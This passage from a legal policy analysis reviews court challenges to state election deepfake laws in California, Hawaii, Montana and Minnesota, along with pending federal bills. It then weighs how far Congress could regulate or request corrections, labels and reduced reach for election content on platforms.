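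The Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act, which Democrats have introduced in several Congresses, would fill that gap. Its central ban closely resembles Minnesota's, including the 60-day period, so it is open to the same objections. Another part of the bill is much safer because it restricts nobody's speech. It would have the attorney general publish correct information if state and local officials failed to correct a falsehood.

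### Deepfake laws in court

States have written many more rules than Congress has. Several of their deepfake laws have failed in court, and others remain in force mainly because judges have not yet decided whether they are constitutional.

| State law | Main rule | Latest known status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 | Platforms must remove candidate deepfakes that users report near an election | A judge struck it down in August 2025 |
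| California AB 2839 | No deceptive election media; satire needs a disclaimer | A judge struck it down in August 2025 |
| Hawaii | No deceptive AI election media without a disclaimer, February to November of election years | A judge struck it down in January 2026 |
| Minnesota | No sharing of deepfakes to influence an election | In force; X's challenge pending |
| Montana | Disclaimers on negative political ads with AI content | The state cannot enforce it against one former legislator and his committee |

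In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez (2025) ruled against California's AB 2839, while agreeing that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. The ruling favoured a group of humorists, including the satirical website The Babylon Bee. The law punished fakes that could harm a candidate but allowed fakes that made one look good, so it favoured some viewpoints. It set stricter rules for ordinary users than for candidates, and it let anyone who received a deceptive item sue for damages, even if the item had not fooled them. Mendez also found the law too vague.

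AB 2655 would have required platforms to remove fakes of candidates after users reported them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Judge Mendez found that it conflicted with Section 230. Congress could remove that conflict by amending Section 230, but a federal version of the law would still be subject to the First Amendment. No appeals ruling reviving either California law is publicly known.

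Hawaii's law carried fines and possible jail time. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the judge found the state had less restrictive options and had not shown that improving people's digital and political literacy would be inadequate. That standard is demanding, because better education may help voters in the long run but is unlikely to help them spot a convincing fake released two days before an election.

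In the Montana case, a committee run by Dan Bartel, a former state legislator, mailed voters AI-generated images of candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins. His lawyers described the images as symbols of legislation (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen*, 2026). A voter could easily have taken them for real photographs, so a disclaimer would have been useful. But in September a judge found Montana's deepfake law likely unconstitutional (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). The order protects only Bartel and his committee (O'Neil, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*, 2026).

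Minnesota's 2023 deepfake law has survived for procedural reasons. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to suspend it because Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes* (Moreno, 2026) reports that a political commentator who had also sued lacked standing.

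X has fared little better so far. It argued that Section 230 overrides the Minnesota law, but Judge Laura Provinzino found that X lacked standing to make that argument. The law applies to people who share deepfakes to hurt a candidate or influence an election, and X had not shown that it ever did so, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X then amended its lawsuit, and the state asked the judge to dismiss that version too, Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports. If a court ever decides whether the law violates the First Amendment, the August ruling on false voting information will help the law's opponents, because the same appeals court applied strict scrutiny to false political speech.

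### The federal bills

Congress has no equivalent law in force. Matthew Shapanka, a lawyer at the firm Covington, described an absence of federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states (Shapanka, in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*). The best-known proposals had support from both parties:

- The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban materially deceptive AI-made audio, images and video of federal candidates when someone distributes them to influence an election or raise money. It exempts satire and some news coverage.
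- The AI Transparency in Elections Act would require a disclaimer on political ads that AI had substantially generated.
- The Honest Ads Act, which Warner helped to introduce in 2017, would extend some broadcast advertising rules to the internet and make large platforms keep public files of political ads.

The Senate Rules Committee approved the first two in May 2024, but the full Senate never passed them. Warner has also sponsored the SAFE TECH Act, which would withdraw Section 230 protection from paid content, among other changes. A platform could then face lawsuits over a deceptive ad it was paid to run. It might respond by checking ads more carefully or by refusing all political ads. A refusal would hurt little-known candidates most.

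None of these bills is known to have become law by December 2026. Any that have not passed when the new Congress convenes on January 3 will expire, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

Congress can require platforms to take down some material. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires them to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. But those images invade a person's privacy and contribute little to political debate. A similar deadline for election posts would let campaigns report their opponents' ads, and a platform with 48 hours to decide might remove lawful ads to be safe.

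### Three requests compared

A senator who makes no threat can lawfully ask a platform to correct a false election date, label an AI-made ad or reduce the reach of a claim that officials stole a race. The three requests differ in how much of each Congress could require and in how much they should worry a critic of jawboning.

Correcting the date has the firmest legal basis. The right date is a public fact, so the senator isn't taking sides in a political argument. The *Mansky* footnote gives Congress some support for punishing people who deliberately lie about the date, though the *Minnesota Voters Alliance* ruling makes that support less certain. Forcing the platform to publish a correction would be harder to defend, because the government would be compelling it to speak, but election officials can always publish the date themselves.

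A label is a fairly modest request because it leaves the ad in place. Courts have long accepted rules that a political ad must name its sponsor, but judges have now ruled against similar requirements for AI disclaimers in California, Hawaii and Montana. A federal rule would be more likely to survive in court if it covered only paid ads, treated flattering and hostile fakes alike, required only a short notice and exempted obvious satire. Even then, a court might reject it on the grounds that a rival's reply or a fact-check would counter the fake well enough.

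The request about the fraud claim has the weakest basis. Accusing officials of stealing an election is political speech, and at first nobody may know whether the accusation is true. A law that limited the accusation's reach would have to survive strict scrutiny, and it would override the platform's own choices about what to show, which *Moody* protects. The request also comes closest to what critics of jawboning fear, because users may never find out that fewer people saw their post or that a senator had asked for that.
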